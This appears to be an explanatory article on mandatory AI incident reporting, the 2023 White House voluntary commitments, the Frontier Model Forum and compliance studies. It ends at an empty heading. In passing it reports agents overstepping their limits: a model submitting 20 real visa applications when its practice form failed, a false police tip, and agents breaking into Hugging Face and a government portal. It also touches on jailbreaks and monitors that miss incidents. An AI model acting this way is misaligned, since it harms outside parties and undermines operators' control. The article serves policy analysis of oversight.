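# Mandatory reporting of AI incidents and the voluntary commitments of 2023

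## What incident reporting is and how it works

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority, and sometimes other companies or the public, that an AI system has caused harm, acted outside its permitted limits or suffered a security breach. Drug makers, airlines and hospitals have long reported their accidents to governments, but the duty is new for AI developers. The safety promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 set no deadline for reporting an incident and named no authority to receive the report. The laws that have followed cover only some events in some places.

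US federal law places no broad duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has yet to cause concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer of 16 September by Merken and Scarcella (2026). Older rules cover some cases. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no stolen data and no injured customers or investors, may not have to tell the public. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force declared disclosure mandatory for all AI companies, though its statement named no penalty and no means of enforcement, as Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

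California and the European Union have binding reporting laws, and New York and Illinois will have them from the start of 2027. The state laws set high thresholds for reporting. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met those thresholds.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks, such as using a web browser to fill in a form. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The guidance describes an agent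 as at least one generative model plus the software that gives the model its tools.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real incident involving form-filling. Anthropic had asked a model to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

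The visa filings harmed nobody, and definitions of an incident differ on such cases. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa filings look very much like one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead defines incidents by their effects, as events that did harm or could have done harm but did not. It calls the second kind near misses, and the visa filings are probably in that group. The federal guidance defines a near miss differently, as something that stopped short of an incident but could foreseeably have become one. An example would be a filter blocking the model just as it reached the live form.

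Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including testing, whether or not the public has access to it. OpenAI's agents were in internal use when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that one of the two models behind the agents was unreleased. They expect developers to run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Outsiders have limited knowledge of this use, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) is a guide for safety teams on addressing that problem with regular risk reports. A law that covered only failures of released products would not cover internal use.

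### From detection to correction

A complete reporting system has seven steps. Someone detects an event, and a legal test called the reporting trigger determines whether the company must report it. If so, the company sends a short notice, followed by a full report. Someone then investigates, other developers learn what went wrong, and the company corrects the fault.

Developers can report only the incidents they know about, and the automated monitors they use to screen their systems miss many. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that started at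 discovery would not have prevented most of that delay.

If the trigger is missing or vague, each company decides for itself what counts as a reportable incident. Wei and Heim (2026) give an example from data-breach law in the conference version of their study. Some states exempted encrypted data from their notification rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves took the encryption key along with the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

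The notice comes early and can be brief, because it is meant to let an authority decide whether to step in while that would still help. It also needs to reach someone who will read it. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox.

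Causes take longer to establish, so many designs leave them to a later, fuller report. Under the European Commission's template, the initial report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive root cause, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines which presume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports. Yet a system that requires only the initial notice gives the authority little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena read the US state laws as requiring no more than that.

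An investigation checks the company's account against evidence, which someone must have kept. The federal guidance asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. If nobody investigates, the developer's account goes unchallenged. Some developers have voluntarily allowed investigations, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, argues that the limited scope of these investigations left important questions open.

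The last two steps are the easiest to neglect because the emergency is over by then. But another developer can repeat the mistake if the government doesn't share the findings, and the same developer can repeat it if nobody checks the repair. GovAI therefore recommends that developers draw up plans to fix what failed and that authorities follow up on them.

In practice the steps overlap, with engineers containing an incident while colleagues draft the notice. Frontier Model Forum staff treat containment and recovery as a separate activity, called incident response, and point out that requiring people to report incidents does not make them able to respond.

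### Why governments require reports

Developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to trade secrecy, limited expertise in government and poor access to proprietary systems. It gives the example of a public warning in 2023 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that advanced AI could threaten biosecurity. The internal studies behind the warning stayed unpublished. Developers also have far more money than regulators. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for fiscal year 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

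Some rules ask companies to assess their own risks. An incident report, by contrast, follows an actual event, so the company has less discretion over what to mention. It can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for before release.

Companies have good reasons not to volunteer this information. A candid report can bring lawsuits and bad publicity that competitors who stay quiet avoid, and Arnold and Llerena note that under voluntary reporting, more forthcoming companies attract more scrutiny. A mandate puts competitors under the same obligation but doesn't remove the fear of liability, so many proposals add some legal protection for companies that report promptly.

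Much of the benefit of a report goes to others. A developer that learns how a rival's agents got out of a test environment can check its own environment for the same flaw, but the rival gains nothing by sharing that information. This is a common reason for governments to intervene, though in other fields they have often done so only after a disaster. More than 100 people died in the 1930s after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug that no one had tested for safety. Gailmard and colleagues trace the path from those deaths to the US drug law of 1938 and then to the 1962 amendments, which required drug companies to report adverse reactions.

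Some evidence suggests that reporting mandates change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 analysis by Kesari, who found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. This is probably because companies that must report breaches have more reason to prevent them. The figure is little evidence of whether firms learn from each other's reports, and AI developers may respond differently from the companies that held consumer data.

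Incident reports are also limited as statistics. If one model has ten reports and another has two, we can't tell which is more dangerous without knowing how heavily people use each. Gailmard and colleagues list this lack of base rates among the problems they leave unsolved.

### What nine older industries suggest

Wei and Heim have made the fullest attempt to learn from incident reporting outside AI. They chose nine US industries with well-established reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used the literature on these industries and on AI governance to identify seven choices that any designer of a reporting system faces. They then sorted a selection of existing systems by those choices and looked for common practice.

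| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety; accountability for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety; security; rights |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard (a flaw in the system); situation (the flaw meets the outside world); near miss; harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory |
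| Reporter's identity | Open; confidential; anonymous |
| What follows a report | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action |

The goal of a reporting system constrains most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require conflicting designs. People who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, so a government that wants both learning and accountability may need two systems.

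That conflict is why the study distinguishes between mandatory and voluntary reporting. Mandates generally apply to incidents above a certain severity. Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Mandatory reports can make up most of what a regulator receives. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in MedWatch, a federal database on the safety of drugs and medical devices, come from device manufacturers that are legally required to report.

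Serious harm is rare, however, and a system that collects only reports of serious harm provides few cases to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Industries usually collect reports of less serious incidents through voluntary channels. The best-known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA cannot punish airlines or pilots, it removes names from the reports, and the FAA, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

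It is doubtful whether AI companies would use such a channel. The US railways copied the aviation model, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim see reasons to expect similarly low participation in AI. Developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and lack the labour unions that help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

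Proposals for AI differ on whether reporting near misses should be mandatory. Gailmard and colleagues would start by mandating reports of severe events only and leave other reports voluntary, so that trivial reports don't overwhelm a small agency. The Frontier Model Forum also prefers voluntary reporting for most near misses, while GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include them. The disagreement is largely about whether developers would report near misses voluntarily. GovAI doubts they would, and the railway experience gives some support to that view.

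Wei and Heim chose industries because reporting was already well established there, and they did no cost-benefit analysis, so their comparison is a better guide to how a reporting system might work than to whether one is worthwhile. All nine cases are American. They also excluded security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, such as the theft of a model, and these may need different procedures.

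### Public incident databases

Several public databases already collect AI incidents, but their entries are different from the reports that developers are legally required to file. The best-known are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which take submissions from anyone and publish a curated selection. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds and classifies online news stories about AI incidents.

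These collections are useful because they include harms that reporting laws for frontier developers mostly don't cover, such as deepfake fraud, and they cost developers nothing. The organisation behind the AI Incident Database calls it "the world's standard measure of AI harms" and says it helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework.

An entry in an incident database is normally based on what a journalist, victim or bystander could see, so it seldom contains the logs, instructions and safeguards an investigator would need to work out why a model misbehaved. Wei and Heim add that industry and government have largely not taken part, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. Because the databases depend on publicity, a rise in their counts may mean only that press coverage has increased. A failure during internal use, with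 no victim outside the company, will not appear in them unless the developer or an insider makes it public.

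## What AI companies promised the White House in 2023

Seven companies made the commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House announced eight more signatories on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

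The July text, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, with some help from outside experts;
2. work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
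3. protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from hackers and insiders;
4. give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
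8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Of the eight commitments, the ones on information sharing, reports of flaws by outsiders, and public reports on models come closest to covering incidents, but none is specifically about them.

### The promises closest to incident reporting

The information-sharing commitment begins with the words "Work toward", so it is a promise of effort. The only definite act it required was for each company to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and best practices. The text provides only that the forum "can facilitate the sharing of information" on new capabilities and emerging threats, so members could decide what to tell each other. Companies were also to "engage closely with governments", but only "as appropriate".

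The White House's public fact sheet of the same day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the commitment in stronger terms than the actual text, announcing that the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments". Anyone who read only the fact sheet could reasonably have expected companies to start sending reports to officials, although a company could keep the actual commitment without sending any.

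The eight companies that joined in September signed a weaker text. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* adds that sharing should be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies have to obey privacy law anyway, but they write their own contracts, so a developer could cite a confidentiality clause as a reason not to share information about an incident involving a customer.

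Under the commitment on outside discovery, companies had to offer "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or add their AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Weaknesses include "unsafe behaviors", so a researcher who found that a model would help with a crime could report it even if the software was working as designed. But the report goes to the company, which has no duty to tell anyone else. According to the fact sheet, such reports would let companies find and fix problems quickly, but the commitment itself covers only finding them. Outsiders also can't test a model that the developer has kept for internal use.

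The commitment on public reporting is the most concrete. For each significant new public release, companies agreed to publish their safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. This is sensible, because publishing which model is best at designing a pathogen could help people misuse it, but each company decides for itself when to withhold findings. Confidential reports to a government would mostly remove the need for the exception.

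These reports are of limited use for learning about incidents because a company writes them when it releases a model. Each report covers only what the company knew by then, and the commitment does not require the company to update it if something goes wrong later.

A rule on incident reporting must specify which events to report, who must report them, to whom, by when, and with what content, as well as what happens to a company that fails to report. The three commitments address these points as follows.

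| Question | Information sharing | Outside reports of flaws | Public reports on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event? | None; only general topics | Discovery of a weakness | Public release of a significant new model |
| Reported by whom? | The companies | Outside researchers and users | The company |
| To whom? | Other members of a forum; governments "as appropriate" | The company | The public |
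| By when? | No deadline | No deadline | No date, but tied to the release |
| With what content? | Unspecified | Unspecified | Evaluations, limitations, societal risks, test results |
| Consequence of silence? | None stated | None stated | None stated |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another firm's systems during a test. A company that had kept all eight promises would not have had to notify any authority of such an incident or meet any reporting deadline. It could have raised the matter in an industry forum. If it later released the model, it might have had to describe the incident in its public report, but only if it considered the behaviour a significant limitation or the test a safety evaluation.

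### Which models, and for how long

The bounties and public reports apply only to models "within scope", which the July text defines as generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises about particular models therefore covered no model on the market at the time. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told its clients that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

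The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the clause covers practically every leading model released since. If the frontier moves with time, the clause covers a new model only when it is more powerful than every other available model, and a company that released the second-best model would not have to report on it. The list of named models supports the fixed date. The clause also includes no measure of whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another, such as a benchmark or the training compute threshold that some later laws use.

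The September text compares a new model with the signatory's own best model instead of the industry's. This makes sense for a company like Adobe or Salesforce, which might never have built anything more powerful than GPT-4 and so might never have had to report under the July wording. The September wording still leaves out any smaller model that a company releases after its flagship. The White House announced Apple's signature without specifying which version Apple had signed.

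The information-sharing promise mentions no particular models, so the scope clause probably doesn't restrict it. This makes little practical difference because the promise requires so little.

According to both texts, the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" replaced them. The clause sets no end date or withdrawal procedure, and it doesn't specify which regulations would count. A company might argue that California's law or the EU's has already superseded part of what it promised. A critic could reply that promises made to the federal government last until there are federal rules.

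The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing AI's risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. It was already preparing an executive order, which President Biden signed that October, and it planned to pursue bipartisan legislation. In September the White House described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". They specified no deadlines or recipients, perhaps because the administration expected to settle such details in binding rules. By the time Apple signed, the White House was calling the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", which suggests a more permanent role.

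The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the text contains no compliance mechanism, but that a company that broke its public promises might face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, and the commission has previously treated broken public promises as a possible violation. This threat is probably stronger for some commitments than for others, because it would be much easier for the FTC to check whether a company had published a report on a new model than to show that it had failed to "work toward" sharing information.

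### The Frontier Model Forum and its 2025 agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they promised to establish or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. The other ten signatories of the White House commitments were not members as of June 2026. Many might not qualify, because members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

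The Forum's founders gave it a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share safety information. An agreement covering only the companies took 20 months. During that time, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and on legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tried some less formal exchanges, such as helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards).

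All the member firms signed the agreement in March 2025. It covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including information on who is behind the attempts.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

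These categories mainly cover what people might do to a model or with it. An agent that breaks into someone else's computers without being told to fits best under capabilities of concern, so a member could probably use the agreement to warn its rivals about it. The Frontier Model Forum describes the arrangement as voluntary and has announced no duty to share and no deadline. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, and the Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and planning for incident response. These restrictions presumably make it easier for a company to tell competitors about its weaknesses.

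Outsiders know little about what members share under the agreement. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, judged that the details of how members implement and use it were unclear. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from the Frontier Model Forum in February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum had used the agreement to develop resources for handling prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. But the update gives no number of exchanges, describes no specific case and does not identify which companies contributed. Outsiders cannot check its claim that the exchanges helped firms make their models safer.

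Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers. The Forum could publish the number of exchanges each year, or how quickly members warned each other, without that risk.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. The technique, adversarial distillation, involves training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The companies have a safety reason to stop it, because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and an obvious commercial reason. The case shows that competitors can cooperate when an outsider threatens all of them, but it is weaker evidence that a company would tell its rivals about its own embarrassing failure.

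Governments are not part of the agreement. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with them. It also warned against letting participation in an information-sharing forum trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. The concern is reasonable, but governments that accept it will need a separate reporting channel to learn about incidents that companies discuss among themselves.

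In the *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the US government. He wanted policymakers to strengthen these and the Forum's channel before creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to tell each other, and on when the public can obtain information that companies volunteer to an agency. Uncertainty about these rules gives companies a reason to withhold information they would like to share.

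The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation that answers to its member companies. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each member firm, and operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 fiscal year. So far, the Forum has worked more on research funding, guidance and shared methods than on scrutinising its members. One recent example is a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, which is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the rating combines how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. A government that received incident reports would need a similar scale to decide which ones to read first, though this one doesn't cover agents that misbehave without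 a jailbreak.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned another body that would deal with incident reporting directly. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays press reports from late September that it would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models and certifying outside auditors. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies originally wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but a draft executive order to provide that oversight did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 and had not yet set out what powers it would have over a company that failed to report.

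## How far the promises were kept, and what critics said

By the end of 2024 the 16 companies had published evidence of doing about half of what they promised the White House, according to the first study to score them all. Their actual conduct is harder to establish, because most of the promises didn't require them to publish anything.

### The 2025 compliance study

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to a passage of the original text. One question was whether a company had added its AI systems to its existing bug bounty programme. A company earned the point if its own published documents showed that it had.

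The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 questions each, giving 480 scores in total. They used material the companies had released by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and safety policies, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team then discussed the rest. The researchers call this substantial agreement, though two people picking between two scores at random would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

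The average score was 52%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple had the lowest, 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other ten companies.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 14 |
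| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% | Anthropic |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Google |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None |
| Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | None |

The lowest score was for protecting model weights. The three questions were whether a company kept its weights in a secure environment, ran a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) earned two points out of three. The paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its text gives the company no points here, but its detailed table gives it all three, which would raise the average to 23%, still the lowest.

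Eight companies scored zero on outside reports of flaws. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for its bug bounty programme but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

The 53% score for information sharing overstates how much the companies shared. Every company earned a point for belonging to a forum, because all had joined the US AI Safety Consortium, a group set up by a federal agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with a government, by signing agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for risk assessment. That access helps officials find out what a model can do, but it doesn't oblige the company to tell them when something has gone wrong. A company could therefore get full marks for information sharing without ever having reported an incident.

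### What the scores leave out

The study's main limitation is that it scores public disclosure, so a company that published nothing would have scored zero even if it had kept all its other promises. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reports obliged companies to make information public.

This matters more for some commitments than for others. A detailed description of how a company guards its weights could help a thief, so the company has good reason to keep quiet, and a zero there is weak evidence of poor security. The researchers reply that at least one company satisfied each of the three questions, which suggests that the others could safely disclose more. That is a fair criticism of the others' openness, but it doesn't show how secure they are. A bug bounty, however, works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that has published no sign of one covering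 its AI systems probably doesn't have one.

Some scores are probably too high. Where a promise was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no audio or image models got their watermarking points automatically. Among the seven that made such models, the average was 84%.

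The study gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for outside reporting of flaws. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a check on the commitments at their first anniversary, reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models and Microsoft's excluded jailbreaks. The companies may have widened their programmes between July and December 2024, or the study may have given them a point for having a programme that outside researchers considered inadequate.

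The 52% average is therefore a poor estimate of how much companies did, and the study is more informative about what they chose to publish. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations. A similar gap remained more than a year later. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks "remains sparse".

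### Published procedures for serious incidents

Wang and colleagues did not assess incident reporting because the companies had not promised it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a twice-yearly assessment of leading developers, includes an indicator for how companies report serious incidents and notify governments. For the late 2025 edition, the Institute searched for a published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none.

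Two of the companies had made narrower promises. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second level of its safety policy. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Both promises depend on how dangerous a model is, so they might not apply when a less capable model does something harmful.

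For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the Institute cited national regulations from 2023 that give providers a legal duty to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. These rules mainly serve to control information and have no direct connection to catastrophic risks.

In the next edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had by then published a compliance framework. The framework describes how the company identifies possible incidents, decides whether they meet the definitions in California and EU law, assembles a response team and reports to the authorities by the legal deadlines. Meta had said it would update a model's published safety report if the model was involved in a major incident. The Institute found nothing comparable from xAI or from Mistral,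 a French developer new to the Index.

OpenAI's entry reads "No policy" because the company said in a survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when testing shows that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. The question was about dangerous test results, so the answer doesn't establish that OpenAI lacked a procedure for incidents. Elsewhere in the survey, the company described formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalating them, but it did not mention notifying a government.

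Anthropic wrote its framework to comply with two laws, which is some evidence that laws can produce reporting procedures where voluntary promises had not. But this is only one company, and a published procedure may not work well in practice. The Index relies largely on public documents and on a survey that four of the nine companies didn't answer, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains. The Index also doesn't grade incident reporting separately. The relevant grade combines ten indicators, including whether a company's leaders endorsed the Institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence, so the evidence listed for each company is more useful here than the grade.

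### Vague wording

Nonnecke (2023) welcomed the commitments in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, but conceded that it was easy to call them "too weak, too vague, and too late".

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often in a weak form. He said the promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws was so loose that a bug bounty programme could exclude many problems with the models and still arguably comply. He could point to a clear failure only where the text was specific. For example, the commitments listed self-replication as something to test for, and Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

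Defenders of vague promises usually point to their flexibility. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching a goal and use one approach in several countries. Flexibility also mattered because the signatories were so different. For example, a promise to secure model weights means little to a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

But a promise can specify its goal and what would count as evidence of reaching it while leaving the method open, as Wang and colleagues recommend. They point to a set of 2024 commitments on AI-generated sexual images that gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to match their different platforms. A reporting deadline would restrict companies even less, because a developer can investigate an incident however it likes and still tell an authority about it within a fixed number of days.

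The compliance evidence supports this criticism. Two trained scorers reading the same documents disagreed on almost a quarter of the items. The companies and the researchers also disagreed about what some promises meant. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

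### No verification

The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (Fortune, 2023). Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that the commitments "should be applauded", but he also wanted companies to have a way to prove that they had kept them (staff comments in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). He worried most about security, because a company can have a security policy that is too weak to stop a serious attacker.

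A year later, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that even when companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders still didn't know the results or exactly what the companies had tested for.

The criticism with the strongest support is that outsiders often could not check whether companies had kept their word. Wang and colleagues could not tell for many companies, even after reviewing hundreds of documents. Anthropic was a partial exception because it had a web page listing the actions it had taken on each commitment. The researchers suggest that every signatory publish something similar, perhaps six months after signing.

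Such reports would make promises easier to track, but they would still be the companies' own accounts. Checking them would require an auditor with access to internal records. Such checks matter even more for incidents than for routine safety work, because a company has more reason to describe a serious failure favourably.

### No penalty

Many critics in 2023 doubted that companies would keep promises that nobody could enforce. Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation called the deal "toothless" in the Tampa Free Press article *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech; Experts Are Unimpressed*. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said many tech companies had a history of breaking such pledges. Kloczko (2023), writing for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, argued that a pledge without a law or executive order behind it amounted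 to telling powerful companies that the government trusted them.

Defenders answered that the alternative in July 2023 was nothing. The United States had no general AI law, and the Associated Press described the pledges as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Some supporters saw them as temporary from the start. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* expressed hope that they would "set the stage for binding and detailed commitments". Paul Scharre of CNAS called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

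The voluntary commitments led for a while to a more binding requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their red-teaming results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats the commitments and the order as parts of the same move toward reporting. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

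The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that the Federal Trade Commission, the other possible source of a penalty, might treat a broken public promise as deceptive. Such a case could be hard to prove, because a low score in the compliance study shows only that the researchers found no evidence of compliance, and the commission would need evidence that a company had misled people. Specific public claims would make better targets. For example, an investigator could check Salesforce's claim about its bug bounty against the programme's rules. But the threat of a deception case gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer claims, which would leave the public knowing less.

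The study can't show whether penalties would have helped, because none of the 16 companies' promises carried penalties and the researchers had no group under binding rules for comparison. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still expected that voluntary testing wouldn't be enough in the long run. "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth", he told Transformer.

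### Freedom to stay out or withdraw

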